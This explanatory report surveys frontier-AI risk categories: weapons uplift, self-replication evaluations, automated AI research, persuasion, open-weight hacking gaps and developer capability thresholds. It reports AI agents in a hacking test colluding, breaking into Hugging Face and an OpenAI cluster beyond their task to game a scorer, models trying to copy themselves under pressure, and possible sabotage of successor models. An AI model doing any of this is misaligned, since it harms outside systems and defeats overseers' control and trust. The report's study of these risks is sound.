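Bacteriophages infect only bacteria, so the study does not show that anyone can design a virus that would cause a human pandemic. Researchers can also test quickly and safely whether a phage kills bacteria in a dish, but a weapons programme would have no comparable test of how a new virus spreads between people. The study does imply that when designs are easy to produce, the bottleneck becomes the capacity to make and test them, which states and large laboratories have and few other actors do.

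General-purpose models are making the design tools easier to use. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that AI agents can increasingly carry out some design work themselves, whereas earlier models could only explain how to do it. This lets more people use the tools and lets experts try far more designs.

Anthropic tests related skills with Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company. The model receives measurements of how well certain RNA sequences perform an undisclosed function, and must predict how well others will perform it and design better ones. Dyno has given the same problem to 57 people from the top of the American job market since 2018, and Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 matches the best of them. The people had two to three hours and the model had a similar limit, so the test covers short design problems and not a research programme. In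 *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, Anthropic says that its public model Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, so the company passes requests in fields such as virology to a weaker model.

### Chemical weapons

A small amount of a contagious virus could in principle multiply and start an epidemic, but the harm from a chemical attack depends on how much of the substance the attacker makes and how well it reaches people. Making enough is a separate bottleneck, because the attacker needs ingredients that governments control, equipment that can handle them, and the skill to avoid being poisoned.

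Finding a poison is usually easier than making and using it. Researchers once set a drug-discovery program to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, and it generated 40,000 in six hours. MIT Technology Review Japan recalled the experiment in September 2026 and noted that many scientists consider existing protections against AI-designed weapons sufficient. Someone with a list of molecules still has almost all of the practical work to do, and well-known chemical agents are already deadly enough for most attackers.

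Evaluators test models on chemistry with question sets and expert red-teaming. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, models matched human experts later in chemistry than in biology. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied on two experts in defence against chemical weapons and asked them to consider attacks that would cause more than 3,000 casualties.

Chemistry reviewers found that Mythos 5 was poor at generating ideas and that only trained chemists could follow its instructions for larger-scale production. Its answers also included invented quantities, worded as confidently as real ones, so a user could find the errors only by redoing the calculations. Anthropic nonetheless reports that people without expertise did significantly better with the model than a control group with only the internet.

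The three chemistry reviewers of Mythos 5.1 disagreed. Two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while the third gave it a score of 0, meaning that it offered nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique, objects to basing a safety judgement on so few people and to the lack of any third-party assessment. The objection is fair, because when three experts' scores range from 0 to 3 on a scale that goes up to 4, the result depends heavily on who takes part.

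### Nuclear weapons

The risk of novices building nuclear weapons ranks low because the main obstacles are physical, above all obtaining the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. Producing either takes large industrial facilities that are expensive to build and hard to hide, and states guard the existing stocks.

Unlike nuclear bombs, radiological weapons need no bomb-grade material, because they spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. They would also do far less damage. Amazon's trial found material uplift only for radiological weapons.

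For nuclear weapons, states are the main concern. States with a civilian nuclear industry may lack practical experience, which states have usually had to gain through years of trial and error or from foreign specialists. David Allison and Stephen Herzog argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) that AI could substitute for some of this knowledge. A state might then need fewer specialists and less outside help, both of which foreign intelligence services watch for.

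Allison and Herzog use an index to model the balance between technologies that help a state build a weapon and technologies that help others detect the attempt. In their simulations, AI speeds up weapon-building technologies along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first and then rapidly, while detection improves in occasional steps. During the rapid phase, other countries become less certain that they would notice a secret programme in time.

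The simulations show what would follow from these assumptions, but they are not evidence that AI has helped any state so far. AI might improve detection faster than assumed, for example by searching satellite images. And a state that gained years of expertise from an AI model would still have to enrich uranium or produce plutonium, which remains the slowest and most visible step. The argument is strongest for countries that can already do this and have chosen not to build a bomb.

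Much of the knowledge about nuclear weapons is classified, so Anthropic relied on NNSA, the US nuclear security agency, to red-team Claude. The two then developed a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into harmless and worrying ones.

Weapons-related conversations are hard to identify because students, doctors and energy engineers also ask about nuclear physics. NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish weapons work from legitimate interest, and Anthropic built the classifier around it. They tested it on artificial conversations so that Anthropic did not have to show the government its users' messages. In 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier had caught about 95% of the weapons-related conversations in this test and flagged no harmless ones.

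Detecting dangerous requests is harder in real use because genuine attempts are so rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one conversation in a million seeks help with a nuclear weapon and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. In a million conversations, it would flag about 1,000 harmless ones and usually the dangerous one, which someone would then have to find among the rest. Anthropic saw false alarms after deploying the classifier, when events in the Middle East led more people to ask about nuclear weapons.

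The classifier is best suited to catching individuals and careless state employees who use Claude. A government with a secret weapons programme would have good reason to avoid an American company's servers and run an open-weight model on its own computers, where neither Anthropic nor NNSA could monitor it.

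## Do autonomy, automated AI research and persuasion belong on the list?

The case for including autonomy is the strongest of the three, because in July 2026 AI agents broke into a company that nobody had told them to attack. Automated AI research could matter more in the long run, but developers disagree about how much it is already speeding up their work. Models can persuade people to change their political opinions in experiments, but a real influence campaign also has to find people who will listen.

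### When the model is the actor

In the threat models for hacking and weapons, the attackers are people who use a model, but in a loss-of-control scenario the model itself is the actor. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

Suppose a company runs a model as an agent on its own network. While working on its task, the model acquires passwords and computing power it was not meant to have. It copies itself to outside machines, so switching off the original no longer stops it. The copies continue the task and damage any systems that obstruct them, which could include systems that a hospital or power company depends on. Refusing harmful requests and banning users would not prevent this, because there is no malicious user.

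Evaluators have concentrated on the copying step, known as self-replication. *RepliBench* has 86 tasks covering four skills: obtaining resources, extracting a model's weights, running the copy on new machines, and keeping it running. One task is to pass the identity checks that financial services require. The UK AI Security Institute tested models on 11 of the 20 groups of tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were best at getting money and computing power, and struggled to install copies and keep them running.

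These tests measure each skill separately, as AISI explains. A model that fails them probably can't replicate itself, but one that passes may still fail to complete the whole sequence. For example, a model with a 60% chance of completing each of four independent steps would complete all four about 13% of the time.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested the whole sequence by telling each model to break into a second computer, copy an AI model and its supporting software there, and start the copy. A run succeeded only if the copy answered requests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, in 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in 0% and GPT-5.4 in 33%. These figures leave out runs in which the model refused, and GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time.

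In another experiment, a small open-weight model from the Qwen family started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to machines in the United States, then Finland, then India. Each copy attacked the next machine. This took 2 hours 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

The targets were easy, with one simple flaw each and no defences. The Claude and GPT models also copied a Qwen model instead of themselves, because they had no access to their own weights. To escape, they would first have to steal those weights from their developer.

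The models were following instructions, so the experiment measured ability rather than tendency. The evidence on tendency is mixed. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication by late 2025. But Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which over half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when researchers put them under operational pressure and gave them access to a cluster of machines.

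Developers have given self-replication less weight. Anthropic had already reduced it to a checkpoint, and in 2026 removed it from the thresholds for its stricter safeguards. Its policy still covers loss of control more broadly. OpenAI keeps self-replication as a research category. Of the government lists, only the American ones leave out loss of control.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The agents that broke into Hugging Face attacked it on their own initiative, though they did not copy themselves. OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym on several models with reduced safeguards. Most of the activity came from an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

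Each agent was supposed to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, running code on 41 of its production servers and downloading four private code repositories. Over the following days they gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed its involvement two days later.

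The apparent motive was to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Some were impossible because of mistakes in the test. The agents had found a way to get the right answers without solving the tasks, but they had read that the scorer would check how they got those answers. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

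OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check. In its preliminary account, OpenAI said the agents had obtained information that helped them cheat, but in August it said the attack had not improved their scores.

The break-in is evidence of capability because the agents found and combined previously unknown flaws in real systems, over several days and without guidance. They also pooled their work, and METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached some of the same milestones, even with much more time. Tests of agents working alone may therefore understate what a large group can do.

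The attack is evidence of behaviour because nobody asked for it. The agents' written reasoning shows they recognised it as outside their task. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% still joined in. Some declined, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". OpenAI later found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. So a model's behaviour can change greatly between settings even if its ability stays the same.

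METR's account is limited because the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, could not run the main model themselves, and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read the transcripts. They did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. But AISI's *Incident Report* describes unsanctioned action by agents in one of AISI's own cyber evaluations that month, so the behaviour was not unique to OpenAI's tests.

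A hacking test would not show whether a model will attack without being asked, so the hacking category does not cover all of this, even though a model that can't hack can't break into anything. A government that tests only models awaiting release also would not have tested the model that did most of the damage.

Underestimating a model's autonomy can also lead a company to leave safeguards off. OpenAI had monitoring software that, by its own estimate, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The software was not running on these tests because the company had underestimated the model, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, whom Constantin quotes. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for its most capable training runs, which uses roughly 20% more computing power.

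OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators suggests in a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, that it might be the last warning shot. The harm was far below any company's threshold for catastrophe. But the agents did serious damage while pursuing only a test score, so a model can be dangerous without seeking survival or power.

### Automated AI research

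A model that improves AI is an indirect threat because it brings every other dangerous capability closer. AISI last estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete was growing nearly sixfold a year. If automated research doubled the pace of progress, that length would grow about 34-fold a year.

If AI research were automated, safeguards would have less time to catch up with new models. A laboratory trial that takes a year to run and publish would describe models several generations old. The first country or company to automate its research might also gain a lead that its rivals could not close, which is why the balance of power appears in Anthropic's threshold.

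Automated research also makes loss of control more likely. A model that writes and tests its successors could sabotage them, and OpenAI's governance framework mentions models capable of inserting hidden flaws that survive expert review. OpenAI tracks self-improvement partly because it could create new challenges for human control. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers machine learning research and misalignment in the same section.

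People who rank automated research highest do so because of these multiplying effects. The case for leaving it off a national security list is that it has no direct victim and no obvious attacker. It is mostly done by AI company employees as part of their jobs, and a safeguard that blocked this work would defeat the purpose of the model. Neither the EU code nor the American government lists it as a separate risk.

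Automated AI research is also hard to measure. UK AISI tests models on simplified research tasks and related software work. In late 2023, the best models almost never completed software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they succeeded more than 40% of the time. But research also involves choosing worthwhile experiments and waiting for the computing power to run them, so success on short tasks is weak evidence of how fast research as a whole would move.

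Developers can instead look at how much of their own work AI does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Leading most of the research is very different from writing most of the code, which Claude already does. Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

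The rise in Claude's share of the work over six months is more worrying than its current level, because even 26% need not mean much acceleration yet. If Claude did its share instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, the whole would take 74% of the original time, making research about 1.35 times as fast. If Claude's share rose to 90%, research would be ten times as fast. The true effect could be smaller if experiments have to wait for chips, or larger if Claude also helps people with the work they lead.

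Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's senior leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

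The companies' figures don't necessarily conflict, because Anthropic measured who led the work and Google DeepMind measured how fast its models improved. A government would need both measures, collected in the same way at each company, to know whether research was accelerating. It now has to rely largely on numbers the companies choose and calculate themselves.

### Persuasion

A hostile state could use a model to run thousands of fake accounts, argue with voters one at a time, or turn people against their own institutions. OpenAI calls this danger "harmful manipulation" in its governance framework, and includes influence operations and election interference in the category. Unlike a cyberattack, a successful campaign might leave no visible damage, and nobody could be sure how many votes it had changed.

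OpenAI dropped persuasion from its main framework in April 2025. Persuasion fitted the company's criteria for tracked dangers poorly, because manipulating opinion is usually gradual and propaganda long predates AI. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved the problem to OpenAI's rules for how its models behave, its restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

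The company's governance framework covers manipulation, but its approach is still exploratory, without detailed tiers like those for hacking. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release works better against many of these risks than testing beforehand. This is reasonable for influence operations, because investigators can look for coordinated accounts, whereas a test of one conversation can't reveal a campaign.

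The EU code has a broader purpose than OpenAI's framework. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, so a danger can qualify even if it would not kill thousands of people. Google DeepMind (2025) added a capability level for models with powerful manipulative abilities, and the April 2026 version of its framework still covers harmful manipulation, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

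To test for manipulation, Google DeepMind (2026) measures people's attitudes, then randomly assigns them to one of three groups. One group uses no AI, another talks to a model that hasn't been explicitly instructed to steer them, and the third talks to a model that has. Researchers then measure attitudes again and check whether behaviour changes too. They study both whether the model changes people's attitudes or behaviour (efficacy) and how often it tries manipulative tactics (propensity).

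In December 2025, *Science* published one of the largest persuasion experiments, by AISI and academic colleagues. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain took part, and 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues. The most persuasive setup moved people's agreement with a position by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. Training and instructions designed for persuasion helped much more than tailoring arguments to the individual. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

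That is a large effect for a short conversation, but the participants had agreed to have one. Outside an experiment, reaching an audience may be the main obstacle, and a campaign that can't do so gains little from better arguments. If a foreign campaign got one voter in a thousand to talk to its model, and each of them moved by 16 points, the average shift across the electorate would be 0.016 points.

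This reply is weaker for chatbots that people already use. The UK AI Security Institute reports that people increasingly use AI to research political issues. A company that quietly steered its chatbot's answers, or a government that forced a company to do so, would already have an audience. Very few actors could do this, but they could reach far more people than an ordinary propagandist.

### Why the lists differ

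The three dangers score very differently on severity, measurability and the number of actors:

| | Severity | Measurability | Actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Potentially extreme and irreversible, though modest so far | Skills are fairly easy to test, but behaviour varies with the setting | Any capable model with enough access, without a human attacker |
| Automated AI research | Indirect, but could make every other danger arrive sooner | Code is easy to count, but its effect on progress is not | A few companies and states with large amounts of computing power |
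| Persuasion | Usually gradual and spread across many people | Opinion shifts are easy to measure in experiments, but effects on elections are not | Many would-be propagandists, but few with a large audience |

OpenAI's tests of severity and measurability explain why the company dropped persuasion from its list and made self-replication a research topic. Automated AI research fits the tests less well, since nobody has a good measure of its effect on progress, but OpenAI tracks it because a sudden acceleration could be impossible to reverse. The EU code counts harm to society, so it includes manipulation. The list in the June order is based on what attackers can do with a model, so dangers that don't involve an attacker don't naturally fit on it.

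Politics may also keep persuasion off government lists. Testers can agree on whether an exploit works, but an agency that tests for harmful manipulation has to decide which political influence is harmful, and its own government has a stake in that decision.

The case for adding autonomy to the American lists is strong after July 2026, and CAISI could start by recording what agents do beyond their instructions in the hacking tests it already runs. For automated AI research, regular reporting by developers would be more useful than a pass-or-fail test. Governments would learn more about persuasion by monitoring real campaigns and checking popular chatbots for covert political steering than by measuring again whether a model can win an argument.

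## How much does it matter who can obtain the model?

Availability determines how many people can misuse a model and whether anyone can stop them afterwards. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download, was about as good at attacking AISI's new test networks as Claude Mythos 5, whose use Anthropic restricts.

### What publishing the weights gives up

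A company that keeps a model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for suspicious activity, ban users, repair a safeguard that fails and withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options by publishing the weights, because people can copy the files and run them on private machines. Before release, the developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users can often undo that training easily.

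One example is GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) launched in August 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House's select committee on China, estimated that removing the model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. Z.ai acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

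GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak to begin with. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques bypassed the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and never worked against safeguarded Claude models. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI, the US testing centre, had found a similar weakness in the previous version. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, yet never refused to build an exploit in the ten tasks that tested this.

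In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that most AI policy ideas assume governments can work through a small number of companies to control how people use powerful models, but open weights remove that point of control.

The best open-weight models are too large to run on an ordinary laptop. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Even at half a byte per parameter, it needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory, dozens of times what a good gaming computer's graphics card holds. A state would have its own machines, but a criminal group would probably have to rent them, and the company renting them out might notice.

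Closed models aren't fully secure either. Rosen and Covino warn that highly capable states and criminals could still steal model weights from most frontier companies.

Open weights also help defenders. Axios reported that when Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's models, the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests for help, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. An organisation can also run an open model without sending confidential data to anyone, and no supplier can change or withdraw the model.

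### The test of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's launch and four days before Moonshot's target date for releasing the weights. They used ExploitBench, a browser-exploit test, and The Last Ones, a simulated company network. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the average ExploitBench score for the leading American models.

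| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws on which the model could run any code it chose, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average steps completed on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The evaluators concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it a way in and directed it to attack. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the offensive work.

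The evaluators called these results preliminary. They had only a small set of tests, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which ones they could run. The Last Ones is also easier to attack than a real, defended network.

As is usual in capability tests, the testers ran the American models without the filters that the public versions have. The table therefore compares only the models' abilities. An ordinary criminal might still get more hacking help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger American model that refuses.

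### How many months behind?

Earlier that month AISI had published its first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. AISI identified the closed model that performed about as well as the open one, then counted the months between their releases. On AISI's 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones it matched only Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months.

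DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, was five months behind on the narrow tasks. On the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking. The estimate of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek's model. AISI gave the network results less weight because it had few ranges, and it could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of a long task. It also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

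In similar internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, AISI measured a gap of six to ten months. The gap has narrowed compared with that figure, but it has barely changed compared with the four to eight months that the institute's trends report gave in 2025. The internal figure is the better guide for hacking because it comes from similar tests.

The open models were also cheaper. A full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Low prices partly make up for unreliability because they allow more attempts. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten on average has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, if the attempts are independent. On a real network, though, failed attempts might alert defenders.

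AISI's July estimate did not show whether open models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. The open model GLM-5.3 soon came close in Anthropic's tests, producing working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In tests by the company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

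The most recent assessment is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and released its weights in November. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi completed the attack on a small corporate network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once, while Mythos 5 only came close. These are too few attempts to show which model is better.

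Kimi did not refuse any requests, and each successful attack cost about $42. The open model arrived four to five months after Mythos 5, which dates from June, and AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had stayed roughly the same. Neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 solved Zero Energy, the hardest range, though OpenAI's two Astra models have. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects that in 2027 open models will match today's best closed ones.

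Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes how Moonshot tried to make the model less dangerous before releasing it by removing security-related material from two stages of training. The company then compared the released version with a full version trained on everything. On Moonshot's own test of recent flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the full version solved 90.5% of tasks within three attempts and the released version solved 81.0%. The failure rate doubled, but if Moonshot's figures are right, a developer can't remove most of a model's hacking ability this way while keeping its general skill at programming.

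### A lead and a deadline

Governments also test foreign models to learn how far along a rival state is. CAISI does this for China, and its tests cover more than hacking. In November 2025 it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking and found it to be the most capable Chinese model up to then, though still behind leading American ones. A country whose models are widely used gains influence even if those models are not the best. CAISI also counted downloads of Kimi K2 Thinking, which in the first month were only a tenth of those for DeepSeek R1, an earlier Chinese model. It measured censorship too, and found that the model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked questions in Chinese, compared with 7% in English.

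CAISI (2026) estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier across hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the gap looked more like two months. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance and included some that are not public, which developers could not easily have trained for. On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, which means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task.

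The estimate depends heavily on what the evaluators test. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's index of hacking tests and got a longer gap for GLM-5.3 than CAISI did:

| Model | Evaluator | What the tests covered | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five domains | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Narrow hacking tasks | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall ability | 6 |
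| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | Hacking | 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

Analysts and politicians draw opposite lessons from such numbers. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, treats the DeepSeek result as reassuring, since the model was no match for the American frontier and gave no evidence that Chinese companies were catching up. The House committees' chairmen concluded from GLM-5.3 that nobody could still assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in hacking. CAISI's figure supports the chairmen's conclusion, but Barry's does not.

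Both lessons can follow from the same gap. Suppose open Chinese models stay exactly six months behind the best closed American models, and the length of hacking task that models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February. The American models would always handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as the Chinese models could. But a year from now, anyone would be able to download a model that handles tasks 2.4 times as long as the best closed model can today. The steady gap might reassure an official worried about China's position, but an official responsible for protecting hospitals would have six months to prepare before an open model matched each new closed one.

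The second problem has already appeared in South Korea. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of its largest banks, reportedly with a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model, according to the House committee.

Rivals can also copy some of a closed model's ability by training their own models on its answers, which is called distillation. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggested this might explain why Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking than at other things, since Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests and there would have been few such answers to copy. Any protection the filters gave was brief, because Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 within months.

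The tests may also miss China's best models. CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and run it on its own servers, but it can't do that with a model that a Chinese company or the Chinese army keeps private. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. That would slow their spread to criminals, but American evaluators would know less about how capable China's models were.

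### What a state can do with a model

A state needs less help from a model than a novice does because it already employs specialists, but it can do more with the help it gets. Suppose an intelligence service has 200 hackers who each break into five networks a year. A model that makes them 20% more productive adds 200 break-ins a year. A gang of beginners that goes from no break-ins a year to ten has improved far more, but it would take 20 such gangs to add as many, and whether there are 20 depends largely on who can get the model.

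Availability matters less for the strongest states, which can build a model, steal one or use a foreign one under false names. Anthropic could reconstruct the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 because the group behind it was using Claude. A group running an open model on its own computers would leave no records with an AI company. Open weights probably make the most difference to states with capable spies but no AI industry, which could retrain a model on secret data without depending on a foreign supplier. These arguments rest on what states already have, because it is so hard to measure how much a model adds to a state's capabilities.

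Armed forces and intelligence agencies want models for much more than hacking. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, lists faster and larger-scale intelligence analysis, operational planning and support for cyber operations among the main uses. China's People's Liberation Army has been looking to build language models into its command and intelligence systems. The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" force and accepts that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment.

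CNAS expects trust to replace ability as the main limit on these uses. An analysis system is more valuable if it can see more secret data, and a planning system is more valuable if it connects to the command network, but this access also makes their mistakes more harmful. War also produces situations unlike those in training. A model that has learned to win engagements might do well in every exercise and then escalate a real crisis, because in the exercises it never had to choose between winning and keeping the conflict contained. Military users also need a model that will deceive an enemy but not its own commanders, whereas developers have mostly trained models to be honest with everyone.

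CAISI's scores for Chinese models in mathematics, science and programming give only a rough idea of their military value. An army with a weaker model could gain more than its rival by connecting the model to better data, and could also do more damage by giving the model authority too early. To judge either effect, intelligence agencies would have to find out which models a foreign army uses and what it lets them do.

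## At what point is a model declared dangerous?

A developer declares a model dangerous when the model reaches a capability threshold, a level of ability the developer described in advance. The developer can still release the model. OpenAI decided in 2026 that Astra had reached the company's highest danger level for hacking, yet Astra models are now available to the public.

A threshold mainly determines which safeguards a model needs. In METR's analysis of companies' safety policies, it is the point at which an ability would pose a severe risk and require new safeguards. It makes sense to choose that point before the model is finished, because by then a company with impatient customers has strong reasons to decide that the model is safe enough.

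Some thresholds specify what a model can help a person do. For instance, a model reaches OpenAI's lower threshold for biology if it enables a novice to create a known biological or chemical threat. Other thresholds are test scores, such as solving 80% of a set of hacking tasks. A score is easy to check, but someone first has to show that models become dangerous at 80% rather than 70%. Thresholds based on help describe the danger more directly, but no single test can settle whether a model has reached one.

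Developers mostly define the dangerous level by how much a model would help someone cause harm, and use test scores as a warning that a model may be close to it. Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, and sets each "critical capability level" at the minimum ability a model would need to do so. It also sets an alert threshold, based on test results and expert opinion, which a model should reach before the critical level.

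The alert has to come early enough to allow for progress between full assessments. Suppose a company considers a model dangerous once it can complete 40-hour hacking tasks, and assesses its models every six months. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, it grows 2.4-fold between assessments, so the alert should go off at about 16.5 hours. If the true doubling time is three months, it should go off at 10 hours.

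Companies can't calculate this margin precisely. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in its original policy because the science of evaluation could not support such an exact figure. It also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, which might miss new dangers or be too cautious. Its staff now make a case from all the evidence. This approach is more flexible but harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what counts as a good risk assessment.

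### Three companies' thresholds

The table paraphrases OpenAI's framework of April 2025, Anthropic's policy of July 2026 and Google DeepMind's framework of April 2026. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026.

| Threshold | Biological and chemical weapons | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Gives novices "meaningful" help that enables them to create known threats | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
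| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human intervention | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal |
| Anthropic, known weapons | "Significantly" helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, potentially catastrophic weapons | None |
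| Anthropic, novel weapons | Replaces the rare specialist a well-funded team would otherwise need | None |
| Google DeepMind, tracked level | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of "significant" harm | None |
| Google DeepMind, critical level | Helps the same actors enough to add expected harm on a "severe" scale | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a "severe" scale |

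Google DeepMind's levels for biological and chemical weapons also cover nuclear and radiological ones.

OpenAI and Anthropic both start by considering the help a model could give people who have some technical training but no special expertise. OpenAI's threshold requires only that the model help them create a threat, while Anthropic's also requires that the model help them use the weapon and that the weapon could be catastrophic. A model that could teach a chemistry graduate to make a small amount of a known poison might therefore meet OpenAI's High threshold but not Anthropic's.

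The companies' higher thresholds also differ. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it enables an expert to develop a dangerous new pathogen. A model does not cross Anthropic's threshold unless it can replace the expert, however much time it saves the team.

Google DeepMind classifies actors by their resources instead of their expertise, and measures how much harm a model adds instead of how much it helps them. To apply this definition, evaluators need a rough estimate of how many people would attempt an attack and how much damage they would do. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research group GovAI, objects that the company doesn't explain how "significant" harm differs from "severe" harm, although this is the only difference between its two levels for these weapons.

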